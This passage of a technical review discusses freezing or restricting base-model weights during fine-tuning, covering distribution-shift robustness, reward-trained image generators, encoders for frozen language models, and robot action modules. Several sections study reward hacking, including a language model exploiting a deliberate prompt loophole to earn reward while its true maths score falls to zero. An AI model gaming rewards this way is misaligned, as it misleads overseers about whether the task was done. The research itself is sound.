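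Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a better-controlled comparison for images in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They used 100 ImageNet photographs per class to adapt CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. They then tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet: a replica, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

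| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| Adapters as in Houlsby and colleagues | 75.0% | 56.9% |
| LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% |
| BitFit | 75.3% | 55.4% |
| Training only the layer normalisation | 74.8% | 55.9% |

The adapters and full fine-tuning learned ImageNet equally well, but the adapters scored 14.4 points higher on the shifted tests. BitFit and layer-normalisation training, shown in the last two rows, kept nearly all of this advantage even though both change some of the base model's own weights. In this experiment, the benefit seems to come from changing few parameters, whether or not the base weights stay fixed.

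A bad starting head probably doesn't fully explain why full fine-tuning did so poorly here. Mai and colleagues built the starting head from CLIP's encodings of the class names, so it was useful from the first step. According to the theory above, that should have limited the distortion.

They then tried a simple repair for the fully fine-tuned model. *WiSE*, short for weight-space ensemble, averages each fine-tuned weight W₁ with its original value W₀:

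W = (1 − c) · W₀ + c · W₁

If a weight started at 3 and fine-tuning moved it to 3.4, keeping half the change (c = 0.5) gives 3.2. This needs a copy of the original weights but no further training. For LoRA it means multiplying the learned change by c, and for an adapter it means multiplying the adapter's output by c. The same method applies to the head.

Averaging improved the adapted models on both ImageNet and the shifted tests, but it improved the fully fine-tuned model enough to overtake them on both. A developer who wants robustness and can store a second copy of the weights may therefore do better by fine-tuning every weight and then averaging the result with the pretrained weights.

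Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights relies on the original model already being able to do the task, as CLIP can. The small model from earlier couldn't do its task before fine-tuning because its head was wrong at the start. With the two sets of weights averaged equally, it predicts 0.73 on (1, 0) and 0.67 on (0, 1), both worse than after full fine-tuning.

### When frozen features fall short

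In the experiments so far, the training data mostly resembled part of the base model's pretraining data, and the test data differed from the training data. The new task's data can also differ from the pretraining data. The frozen features may then be poor from the start, even if the training and test images come from the same collection.

Khazem tested bottleneck adapters on several tasks of this kind. They beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, but lost on house-number photographs (SVHN) and food photographs (Food101) when the base model was small:

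| Dataset and base model | Head only | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 5 million parameters | 44.5% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| House numbers, 22 million | 54.5% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| House numbers, 86 million | 65.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Food, 5 million parameters | 66.0% | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| Food, 22 million | 68.8% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Food, 86 million | 84.3% | 90.9% | 84.4% |

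Training only the head worked very poorly on house numbers, so the frozen features lacked something the task required. Khazem attributes the adapters' smaller losses to these tasks needing many new directions in feature space. A rank-16 adapter in the smallest model covers only 16 of 192 directions. Raising the rank to 64 in the middle-sized model closed about half of the gap on house numbers, which fits this explanation.

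Khazem describes these four as the only losses in the main benchmark, but the smallest model also did worse with adapters on CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 96.7%). In an additional test on aircraft types, it scored 65.7% with adapters and 72.5% with full fine-tuning, a larger gap than any of the four.

All methods used a learning rate of 0.001, which is high for full fine-tuning and probably hurt its results. The adapters' wins are therefore less convincing than their losses. Those wins include the reversal on food with the largest model, where full fine-tuning did worse than it had with the middle-sized one.

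Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, also used images from DomainNet but found the reverse of Kumar's result. They trained a vision transformer on one of the dataset's six image styles at a time and tested it on the others. Training only the head gave the lowest average score, 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. LoRA, adapters and three other methods that train few parameters had similar scores to one another.

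Several differences could explain this, though nobody has isolated the cause. The two groups used different pretrained networks and different versions of DomainNet, and the theory allows full fine-tuning to do better when the features aren't good enough. Kumar and colleagues trained on sketches, while Li and colleagues averaged over six training styles, including diagrams and quick doodles that look little like the photographs in ImageNet. Li and colleagues also reported each run's best score on the unfamiliar styles during training, whereas Kumar and colleagues used familiar data to decide when to stop training. The early-stopping test by Kumar and colleagues suggests that this last difference accounts for only a couple of points.

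The trade-off in the paper's title concerns *adversarial* robustness, the ability to withstand tiny changes that an attacker makes to an image to cause a mistake. On a set of everyday objects, the share of attacked images that the models still classified correctly rose to about 25% early in training, then fell to about 10% while ordinary accuracy stayed high. This happened with LoRA and adapters as well as with full fine-tuning, although the decline was slightly more gradual for modules in or near the attention layers. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles instead rose and then levelled off, roughly in step with ordinary accuracy.

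### Choosing which layers to train

Sometimes a developer has a few labelled examples of the new kind of data and can adapt the model to it directly, usually by retraining the last layers and freezing the early ones. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tried training each part of the network in turn and found that retraining the last layers is often the wrong choice. Their method trains one block of the base model's own layers and freezes the rest, with no added module.

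| What changed | Full fine-tuning | Best part alone | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images became blurred or noisy (CIFAR-C) | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| Classes contained new kinds of object (Entity-30) | 79.3% | 81.2% | A later block |
| Gender no longer predicted hair colour (CelebA) | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |
| Tissue scans came from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 92.3% | 95.6% | Embedding layer |
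| Satellite images came from other regions (FMoW) | 38.9% | 44.9% | Last three attention blocks |

The pattern makes sense if each kind of change disturbs one stage of the calculation. Suppose a faulty camera halves the brightness of every image. Doubling the weights applied to the pixels fully corrects this, so every later layer receives the same input as before. If the labels change but the images don't, the early layers still work and the correction belongs in the final layers. Lee and colleagues prove versions of both cases for two-layer networks. In a more artificial test, they damaged one block of a trained network with random noise. When they damaged the first block, retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer.

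The small model can also show why training the extra layers does harm. Let v = 1 and b₁ = 1, which are already correct, and let b₂ = 0 because x₂ has never been needed. The few new examples all have the input (0, 1) and the answer 1. If v stays frozen, b₂ rises to 1 and the model is correct on every input. If v trains too, v² − b₂² stays at 1, and training ends with v ≈ 1.27 and b₂ ≈ 0.79. The model is then correct on (0, 1), but it predicts 1.27 on (1, 0), which it used to get right. The solution here is to freeze the head and train the features, the opposite of the solution in the earlier example.

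Lee and colleagues found an even larger difference when they adapted models without labels. The method they used adjusts the model on each test image so that its predictions for altered copies of the image become more confident and consistent. The unadapted model scored 46.5% on corrupted ImageNet images. Adapting only the first block as the images arrived raised the score to 49.0%. Adapting every layer reduced it to 1.8%, as the updates accumulated and destroyed the pretrained features.

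With labelled data, the advantage of training a single block is usually a few points, and on CIFAR-C it shrank as the number of new examples grew. Finding the right block also takes a separate training run for each candidate. Lee and colleagues tried an alternative that needs less computation, giving each set of weights its own learning rate, proportional to the size of its gradient divided by the size of the weights. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets they tested, but on some it fell well short of the best single block. With reversed labels, for example, it scored 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for the best block.

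### Where shortcuts sit in a network

Choosing which layers to train is harder when a developer has no examples of the new data and worries that training will teach the model a shortcut. If shortcuts always formed in the same layers, the developer could freeze those and train the others. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for such layers in four kinds of image network and didn't find any that worked in every case.

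Three training sets each contained a misleading clue. In the first, a digit blended strongly into the corner of each picture nearly always matched the picture's class. In the second, the background nearly always matched the type of bird, and in the third, gender was correlated with hair colour. Each set also had a clean version in which the clue was useless. One network's error on clean test pictures was 7.2% after clean training and 52.4% after training with the misleading digits.

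To find where the damage arose, the researchers trained networks in which some blocks learned from the clean data and others from the misleading data. Suppose a network trained only on clean data has an error rate of 5%, and one trained only on misleading data has an error rate of 25%. The shortcut would then add 20 percentage points.

- Combine clean early blocks with misled later ones, and suppose the error is 10%. Clean early blocks have prevented 15 of the 20 points, so 75% of the damage depended on those blocks *encoding* the misleading clue.
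- Combine misled early blocks with clean later ones, and suppose the error is 7%. Two of the 20 points remain even though the later blocks learned from clean data, so 10% of the damage comes from the early blocks *forgetting* the genuine features.

No single block accounted for all the damage in any of the networks. When the researchers tested blocks one at a time, the contributions often added up to well over 100% for encoding and far less for forgetting, so the blocks evidently depend on one another. The researchers therefore measured how the damage grew as they included more blocks, starting from the input.

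Where the networks encoded the clue varied a lot. With the digit in the corner, a small vision transformer encoded it mainly in the second and third of its six blocks, while two of the three convolutional networks mostly used the fourth. With gender and hair colour, all four networks encoded the clue mainly in the fifth. This seems reasonable, since a digit is a simple local pattern and gender takes more processing to recognise. Dataset and architecture together explained 83.8% or 87.0% of the variation in where encoding happened (the paper gives both figures). Where forgetting happened depended more on the optimiser and on how reliably the clue matched the answer.

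Training the last layer gave more consistent results. In networks whose other blocks had all learned from misleading data, training only the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the added error. The genuine features were mostly still present in the network, but the last layer had not been using them before it was retrained. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' CelebA result, where retraining the last layer worked best.

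The opposite combination is more relevant to freezing. When the earlier blocks were all trained on clean data and only the last layer on misleading data, the shortcut did almost no harm for the digits and the bird backgrounds, though it kept up to about 18% of its effect for hair colour. Good features therefore largely protected the last layer in these cases, but the earlier blocks had learned the same task from data in which the clue was useless, so their training favoured discarding it. An ordinary pretrained model hasn't had that training, so it may represent the clue clearly. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that networks with early blocks trained on clean data did worse on test data where the clue always held.

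Finally, they checked whether a developer could use these measurements to choose what to freeze. They briefly trained the last layer and then the whole network on misleading data, froze all but one block, and continued training. A statistical model based mainly on the measured encoding and forgetting explained about a third of the variation in how much this reduced the damage. That is better than chance, but not good enough to pick a block with confidence. The measurements also require a clean version of the training data, and a developer who had one could train on it instead.

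## Training on a reward with the base fixed or free

Shortcuts can come from a flawed reward as well as from misleading clues in the training data. This is easy to see in image generators, because anyone can look at the pictures.

An image generator g turns random noise x₀ into an image g(x₀) that should match a text prompt. The noise is a long list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Most generators are *diffusion models*, which refine the noise over many steps. *Distilled* generators imitate them in one to four steps.

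To improve the images, developers can score them with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a picture. If the reward is *differentiable*, gradients can pass from the score back through the image and into the generator. This gives training far more information than the right-or-wrong rewards discussed earlier, which supply about one bit per attempt. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the gradient has over three million numbers, one for each colour value, and each shows how to change that value to raise the score. Some of these changes improve the picture, but others only add patterns that the reward model overrates.

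In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SANA-Sprint, a distilled generator with 0.6 billion parameters, directly on a reward of this kind. The reward combined three models of human preference with a score for how well the image matches its prompt. Direct training introduced drastic artefacts that substantially raised the reward. In a simpler test, the reward was redness, measured as the amount of red minus the average of green and blue. Direct training collapsed to pure red images within a few steps, so the researchers had to lower its learning rate to get a usable comparison.

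### Choosing better noise

The alternative is to leave the generator alone and look for noise that it turns into a better image. An earlier method, ReNO, does this separately for every image, adjusting the noise over 50 rounds. With SANA-Sprint this takes about 30 seconds per image instead of 0.2. A noise hypernetwork f learns to make the adjustment in a single pass:

new noise = x₀ + f(x₀)

Training needs a target that balances reward against staying close to the base model. Eyring and colleagues use the *reward-tilted distribution*:

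p\*(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(r(x))

Here p_base(x) is how often the base generator produces image x, and r(x) is the image's reward. Suppose the generator produces only two images, equally often, with rewards of 0 and 1. The weights are then 1 and 2.72, so the tilted distribution gives the first image a probability of 27% and the second 73%. An image that the base generator never produces also has zero probability in the tilted distribution, however high its reward.

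Let p be the distribution of images after training. Its KL divergence from the target is

D(p ‖ p\*) = D(p ‖ p_base) − average reward + constant

Minimising this objective raises the reward while limiting drift from the base model. In a distilled generator, though, the drift term is impractical to compute because it requires the exact probability of producing a given image. A developer who trains the generator directly therefore cannot reliably calculate the term that would limit its drift.

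Eyring and colleagues get around this by tilting the noise instead of the images:

p₀\*(x₀) ∝ p₀(x₀) · exp(r(g(x₀)))

Passing noise from this distribution through the frozen generator produces images that follow p\* exactly. An image's probability is the total probability of the noise inputs that produce it, and the formula multiplies each of those inputs' probabilities by the same factor because they all lead to the same image.

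The loss for training the hypernetwork is then the average over random noise of

½ · ‖f(x₀)‖² − r(g(x₀ + f(x₀)))

The first term is half the squared size of the change to the noise, and the second is the reward of the resulting image. Gradients pass through the frozen generator, but only the hypernetwork's parameters change.

### When the penalty equals the KL divergence

The squared-size penalty stands in for the KL divergence between the new noise and the original noise. The exact divergence is the average of

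½ · ‖f(x₀)‖² + Tr(J) − log |det(I + J)|

J is the matrix of rates at which f's outputs change with the noise. The trace Tr(J) is the sum of J's diagonal entries, and the determinant measures how much the hypernetwork stretches or squeezes the space of noise.

If the hypernetwork adds the same amount to every noise input, J is zero and the penalty is exact. For example, shifting one noise value by 0.5 gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

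The penalty is less accurate when the change depends on the input. Suppose the hypernetwork halves the noise number, so f(x₀) = −0.5x₀. The average squared change is again 0.25 and the penalty 0.125, but the true KL divergence is 0.318. The penalty is therefore too small when the hypernetwork shrinks the noise, and shrinking the noise reduces the variety of the images.

Eyring and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Let L be a number such that, for any two noise inputs, the changes f makes to them differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. If L is below 1 and the noise has d numbers, the error is at most

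d · (−log(1 − L) − L)

which is roughly dL²/2 when L is small. In the halving example, L is 0.5 and the error reaches the limit, 0.193. The limit grows with the amount of noise, so with 10,000 noise numbers and L = 0.1 it is about 54, far too large to guarantee much. Nothing in training enforces L < 1 either. Eyring and colleagues rely on two things to keep L small: the hypernetwork starts with an output of zero, and the penalty discourages large changes.

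### How far the images can drift

The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, links the noise to the images. If the same function processes two sets of inputs, the KL divergence between the outputs can't exceed the divergence between the inputs:

D(new images ‖ base images) ≤ D(new noise ‖ original noise)

The generator can turn different inputs into the same output, which hides differences, but it can't create new ones. Shifting one noise number by 0.5 therefore produces a divergence of at most 0.125 in the images, whatever the generator does with the noise. For example, if it makes a light picture when the number is positive and a dark one when it is negative, the shift raises the share of light pictures from 50% to 69%, a divergence of about 0.075.

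A divergence limit of 0.125 also restricts how common any flaw can become. If 1% of the base model's images have the flaw, at most about 9% of the new images can have it. The divergences of independent noise numbers add up, so with 10,000 of them, under the same limit each can shift by only 0.005 if all shift equally.

This argument depends on freezing the generator, because the same function has to produce both sets of images. If the generator also changed, the images could drift any distance even if the noise stayed the same. The guarantee also depends on the true divergence of the noise, so it is weaker than the penalty would indicate whenever the penalty underestimates that divergence.

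### What the image results show

Eyring and colleagues tested the generators on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image matches its prompt in the objects shown and their number, colour and position. This check was not part of the reward, and the test prompts were not in the training set. The table gives mean scores for SANA-Sprint.

| Generator steps | Base model | Direct fine-tuning | Noise hypernetwork |
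|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Four | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Direct fine-tuning lowered the generator's GenEval score. If GenEval is a fair measure of quality, this meets even the strict definition of reward hacking. The hypernetwork raised the score at every number of generation steps, although it was trained using only one-step generation.

The hypernetwork runs once before the generator starts, so one-step generation takes two network evaluations. A fairer comparison is therefore with the two-step base model, which scored 0.72, while the one-step model with the hypernetwork scored 0.75. The four-step base model reached only 0.73, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

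The direct baseline and the hypernetwork method both trained a rank-128 LoRA on the same frozen generator, with the same reward and learning rate. They also trained about the same number of parameters. The hypernetwork adds about 0.3 billion, which is about half the generator's 0.6 billion. Training fewer parameters didn't help the direct method, whose one-step score was 0.68 at rank 64, 0.65 at rank 16 and 0.59 at rank 8.

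So the difference must come from where the LoRA acted, from the penalty, or from both. In direct fine-tuning, the LoRA could change how the generator turns noise into an image, while in the hypernetwork it could only set the noise. The direct method's listed settings include no penalty for drift. Separating the two explanations would require training a hypernetwork without its penalty or finding a workable penalty for the direct method.

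Direct fine-tuning may have done worst with four steps because the altered generator runs at every step, so its errors can build up, while the hypernetwork acts only once.

The hypernetwork gained about half as much as ReNO, which scored 0.81, but took only 0.3 seconds per image. It also raised the average similarity between images of the same prompt from 0.780 to 0.825, on a scale where identical images score 1. The change is modest, and Eyring and colleagues see no collapse in it, but some increase is to be expected from a method that favours high-scoring noise.

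### Exploiting a flawed reward through a frozen generator

The tilted distribution gives more weight to images the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose one noise input in 1,000 leads to an image with an odd texture, and the reward model overrates that texture by 5 points. The formula multiplies its weight by exp(5), or about 148, so the texture appears in 13% of images. If the reward model overrates it by 10 points, it appears in 96%. The loss aims for this distribution, so the texture becomes common even when the method works as designed.

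Freezing the generator limits which images can appear, but not how often a bad one appears. The penalty discourages making rare images common, but a large enough error in the reward outweighs it. Developers can give the penalty more weight by dividing the reward by a constant. In the second case, dividing it by 4 brings the texture down from 96% to about 1%, but also weakens the reward just as much where it is correct.

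A frozen network may also be able to produce things that nobody has seen it produce. Elsayed and colleagues got unchanged image classifiers to do unrelated tasks just by altering their inputs, and unusual noise might make a generator produce equally unexpected images.

The redness test is the closest thing here to an experiment on this question. Redness is a poor measure of quality, and the hypernetwork did make the images redder. Their score from ImageReward, a separate model of human preference, didn't drop significantly, whereas direct fine-tuning raised redness but lowered that score. In this case, the frozen generator and the penalty together limited the harm from a bad reward, though the hypernetwork still optimized for it.

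ReNO searches harder than the hypernetwork for noise that scores well on the same human-preference reward, and its images scored even higher on GenEval. Optimizing this reward further therefore seems to have brought real improvement. The result could be different with a more flawed reward, including one that a developer reads from a frozen model's activations.

### A frozen language model with a trained encoder

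*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to language models. Its module is an encoder with 107 million parameters that reads the frozen model's last-layer activations for a question and produces four blocks of four vectors each. The vectors go into the model after the question, much like a soft prompt, but they are different for each question. The frozen model processes each block before the encoder makes the next. After the last block, the model writes its reasoning and answer as ordinary text.

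The encoder first learns to produce vectors that replace written reasoning. One copy of the frozen model receives the question and the first few steps of a worked solution, while another receives the question and the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the encoder until both copies assign similar probabilities to the rest of the solution. A second loss term keeps the model close to its normal behaviour. The model writes an answer with the vectors in place, and this term penalises the KL divergence between its predictions without the vectors and with them.

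In the second stage, the model makes eight attempts at each question and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest. Policy gradients then update only the encoder, and the loss no longer penalises drift.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last two columns are for models whose own weights changed during training on worked solutions. Tire and colleagues took the same-data figures for Llama 1B and Llama 3B from another paper, so those figures may come from different test settings.

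| Model | Frozen | Encoder, first stage | Encoder, after reward training | Weights trained, same data | Weights trained, fuller solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 44.0% | 44.2% | 48.7% | 61.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3B | 75.8% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 8B | 72.3% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 77.6% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 74.8% | 81.8% |

The encoder improved every frozen model, though the large gain for Llama 8B is partly due to formatting. With a bare prompt, that model often kept writing after it had answered. In its normal chat format, it scored 78.4% without the encoder. Reward training itself added 1.4 to 4.5 points on three of the models and nothing on Llama 8B.

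How the encoder compares with training the model's own weights depends on the training data. The encoder's dataset consists of terse calculations. Training the weights on these helped the smallest model a great deal but made both 3B models worse. Training the encoder on the same data did not cause this harm, perhaps because the frozen model still produced most of the reasoning in its usual wording. Training the weights on complete written solutions gave better results than the encoder on all four models.

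Tire and colleagues also trained both kinds of system on the same fuller dataset, using Llama 3B. Compared with the model with trained weights, the encoder scored 2.5 points lower in maths and 1.0 point lower in science, but 6.2 points higher on common-sense questions, which the training data did not include. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, where training less of the model sometimes helps on unfamiliar data.

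Freezing the base model didn't preserve its accuracy when the encoder was trained without the term that keeps behaviour close to normal. The first stage of training cut Qwen's accuracy from 77.6% to 42.9% and shortened its answers from 273 tokens to 80. With the term, accuracy rose to 78.8%, though the base weights were the same in both versions. The term worked best when applied to answers that the model wrote with the vectors in place. When Tire and colleagues applied it to the reference solutions instead, accuracy was 74.0%, below that of the frozen model.

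INTACT shows that reward training can improve a language model through a module that changes only its input. It doesn't train any model's own weights on a reward, so it doesn't show that freezing them prevents reward hacking. A reward that checks the final answer to a maths problem is also harder to exploit than one from a model of human preference.

### Restricting the directions of weight updates

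Another approach lets the base weights change but limits the directions they can move in. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They used maths problems whose prompts contained a deliberate loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The *true reward* is the model's score on problems without the loophole.

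They first gave the model a small amount of ordinary supervised training on clean examples. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main output directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. These became the trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, a projection removes every part of the gradient G that lies outside them:

G_trusted = U · Λ · Uᵀ · G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the directions that mattered more in the clean training. Suppose a layer has two outputs and only the first is a trusted direction. If the gradient is 0.3 for the first output and 2 for the second, the projection keeps the 0.3 and discards the 2.

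| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model's score with the loophole available reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, while its true reward fell to zero. The projection kept the true reward above 0.5 through both passes. The models with projection also reached slightly higher peaks, so they didn't avoid hacking just by failing to learn.

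The results show a delay, possibly a short one, before the model exploits the loophole. With five or ten trusted directions, the model resisted the loophole for about 200 steps. If the stated batch size counts attempts, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column reports results from just before that resistance ends. With a single direction, the model resisted it for all 400 steps. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

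The method also needs clean examples that show the right way to solve the task, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require. The trusted directions come from training on those examples, so they may not exclude every shortcut. If exploiting a loophole changes the same outputs as solving the task honestly, the projection doesn't filter it out.

### LoRA rank and policy divergence

LoRA also restricts updates, but it learns their directions from the reward training, without a clean reference to guide them. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) examines how LoRA's rank affects the KL divergence between a language model and its starting point. They trained three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems, using ranks from 4 to 128.

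Divergence rose with rank in all three models, and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. But higher divergence didn't mean lower maths scores. With no KL penalty, the Gemma model scored 48.2% on school maths at rank 4 and 52.3% at rank 128.

Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on divergence that rises with rank, for a single-layer network. It contains the factor

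(2√r + √d + √k)²

for a matrix with d rows and k columns. In a matrix 4,096 wide, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises this factor by only about 30%, much less than the measured divergence rose. The formula predicts the right direction but probably misses most of what happens in a real model.

They then compared a rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma, with and without a KL penalty. The LoRA runs had about a tenth of the divergence of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning ended with a reward of 3.0 with the penalty and zero without it. LoRA ended just below 4.0 in both cases.

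The learning rate may explain part of this. The study used fixed settings, including a learning rate of 0.000005. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a rate that was safe for LoRA could have been too high for full fine-tuning. The experiment also used one random seed and only 300 training steps.

Restricting updates can help even when there is no pretrained ability to protect. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) froze random weights in a network that estimates future rewards for simulated robots and trained only a LoRA on top. This gave the best or competitive results on most tasks. The frozen weights contained no knowledge, so any benefit came from limiting how the network could learn.

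Full fine-tuning drove Gemma's score to zero, which is also a different failure from reward hacking. Rottman and colleagues didn't test whether a low rank stops a model from exploiting a flawed reward. In SANA-Sprint, direct fine-tuning did worst at the lowest rank, so developers can't rely on a low rank alone to prevent reward hacking.

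## Attaching a robot-action module to a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. To control a robot with one, developers attach a module that outputs movements, and they call the combination a *vision-language-action model*. They hope that what the base model learned from the web, such as what spoons look like and where people keep them, will carry over to the robot. But pretraining usually includes no robot data, so the base model may have to change before the module can use it well.

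### How the action expert works

The earliest of these models generated movements one token at a time, as they would words, which is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST, which works this way, takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has an *action expert* instead. This is a second, smaller transformer that outputs continuous numbers such as joint angles, and it lets the robot update its movements about 10 times a second instead of 1.3. In the version that Driess and colleagues studied, the language part of the base model has 2 billion parameters. The action expert has 300 million, which start at random values.

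Both networks have 18 layers. At each layer, the expert's attention uses the keys and values that the base model computes for its image and text tokens. The base model never attends to the expert. This layout is much like that of a side network.

The expert learns by *flow matching*, which trains it to turn random noise into a movement. Let a be the right movement, ε some random noise, and τ a number between 0 and 1. The expert receives the mixture

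τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

and has to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose a is 0.8, ε is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is −0.1 and the right prediction is 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the way adds 0.9 and arrives at 0.8. When the robot is running, the expert starts from pure noise and gets to a movement in a few steps. In π0 each output is a short sequence of movements, not a single number.

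### Why the new module's gradients might do damage

The expert's loss can also train the base model, because gradients flow back through the keys and values. But these gradients are multiplied by the expert's weights, which start out random, so early in training the gradients may push the base model in unhelpful directions.

Training a new action expert can distort the base model even when each has only one weight. Suppose the base model has weight w = 1, so for an input of 1 it outputs k = 1. The expert multiplies k by its own weight e, and the correct answer is 1. Setting e = 1 would solve the task without changing the base model, but suppose e starts at −0.5. The output is then −0.5, and the gradient of the squared error for w is 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 1.5, so training lowers w. If both weights train in very small steps, w falls to about 0.87 while e is negative, then climbs to 1.20 as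 e settles at 0.83. The expert's output is now correct, but anything else that relies on k receives 1.20 instead of 1. Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of distortion with new output heads. With a stop-gradient on k, w stays at 1 and e rises to 1.

In a robot, the damage might show up as poor attention to instructions. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) describes a robot that was supposed to put a spoon in the dish container but grasped a piece of trash instead. The company hypothesizes that the expert's gradients interfere with how the base model processes language, so the combined model picks up on other correlations first.

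A comparison by Driess and colleagues supports the view that the random weights are to blame. They tested a design called Transfusion, which uses the base model's own weights to produce continuous movements and adds only small new layers to read and write those movements. It followed instructions better than π0, which adds a whole new network. The two designs also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

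### Knowledge insulation

The remedy that Driess and colleagues propose is *knowledge insulation*. It puts a stop-gradient wherever the action expert reads from the base model. With b for the base model, a for the action expert and sg for the stop-gradient, the expert's attention scores for the base model's tokens are

Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ

and the result of its attention is

P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

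Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, P_ab holds the expert's attention weights on the base model's tokens, and P_aa holds its weights on its own tokens. Both the keys and the values need the stop-gradient, because a gradient could flow back through either one that lacked it.

On its own, this would leave the base model with no training on movements. Driess and colleagues therefore also train the base model to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. A method called FAST makes these tokens by compressing a sequence of movements into a short code. The expert can't attend to the tokens during training, because it could copy the answer from them. The robot doesn't use them after training. The base model also keeps training on image captions, questions about pictures, object locations and plans for robot tasks.

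So the base model is not frozen. All of its weights can change, and only one of the losses is unable to change them:

| Design | Do the base weights change? | Does the expert's loss change them? | What else trains the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base | No | No | Nothing |
| Knowledge insulation | Yes | No | Action tokens and language data |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | Action tokens and language data |
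| π0 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Insulation doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities, because training on action tokens can also cause forgetting. Training includes language data partly to prevent this.

### Against a frozen base and an unshielded one

With the base model frozen, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts and did poorly at putting items in a drawer. The added module had 300 million trained parameters and could read every layer of the base model, so a lack of parameters is an unlikely cause. Driess and colleagues conclude that the frozen activations don't contain what a robot needs, since pretraining never required it. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did build a working captioning system on a frozen language model, but their new part supplied the input, and the output was ordinary text, which the model could already produce.

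Other developers freeze the base model only temporarily. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) describes WALL-OSS, a robot model whose base model first learns to predict discrete actions. The developers then freeze the base model while they train the new flow-matching module, and unfreeze it to train everything together. This is the same order as training an output head before full fine-tuning, and it lets the new module move past its random initialization before joint training begins.

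The comparison with joint training, which is the same method without the stop-gradient, was much closer. Insulation scored higher on the drawer and shirt-folding tasks, and Physical Intelligence gives p-values of 0.049 for the drawer and 0.083 for the shirts. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Each model had only ten attempts per task, so this is fairly weak evidence. Joint training also did well at clearing a table when the training data came from a single type of robot, but it fell behind when the data came from many types.

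Letting the expert's gradients through made robots worse at following instructions when the training mix had no captions and questions, but jointly trained robots could also follow instructions well when it included them. For objects that the robot had never handled in training, the language data helped most, and the stop-gradient made a significant difference when that data was missing. The language data and the stop-gradient therefore seem to protect partly the same thing. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) add that in tests of π0.5, a successor to π0, web data had no statistically significant effect on overall task success and mainly helped with unfamiliar objects.

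Training speed improved the most. On the table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance, and each of the insulated model's steps takes only about 20% more computation. But the stop-gradient probably isn't what made training faster. π0 lacks the stop-gradient, but it also lacks the action tokens and the language data. π0-FAST, which trains on action tokens and has no action expert, so it needs no stop-gradient, learned just as quickly as the insulated model, though it took twice as long to clear the table.

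### Testing tokens and gradients separately

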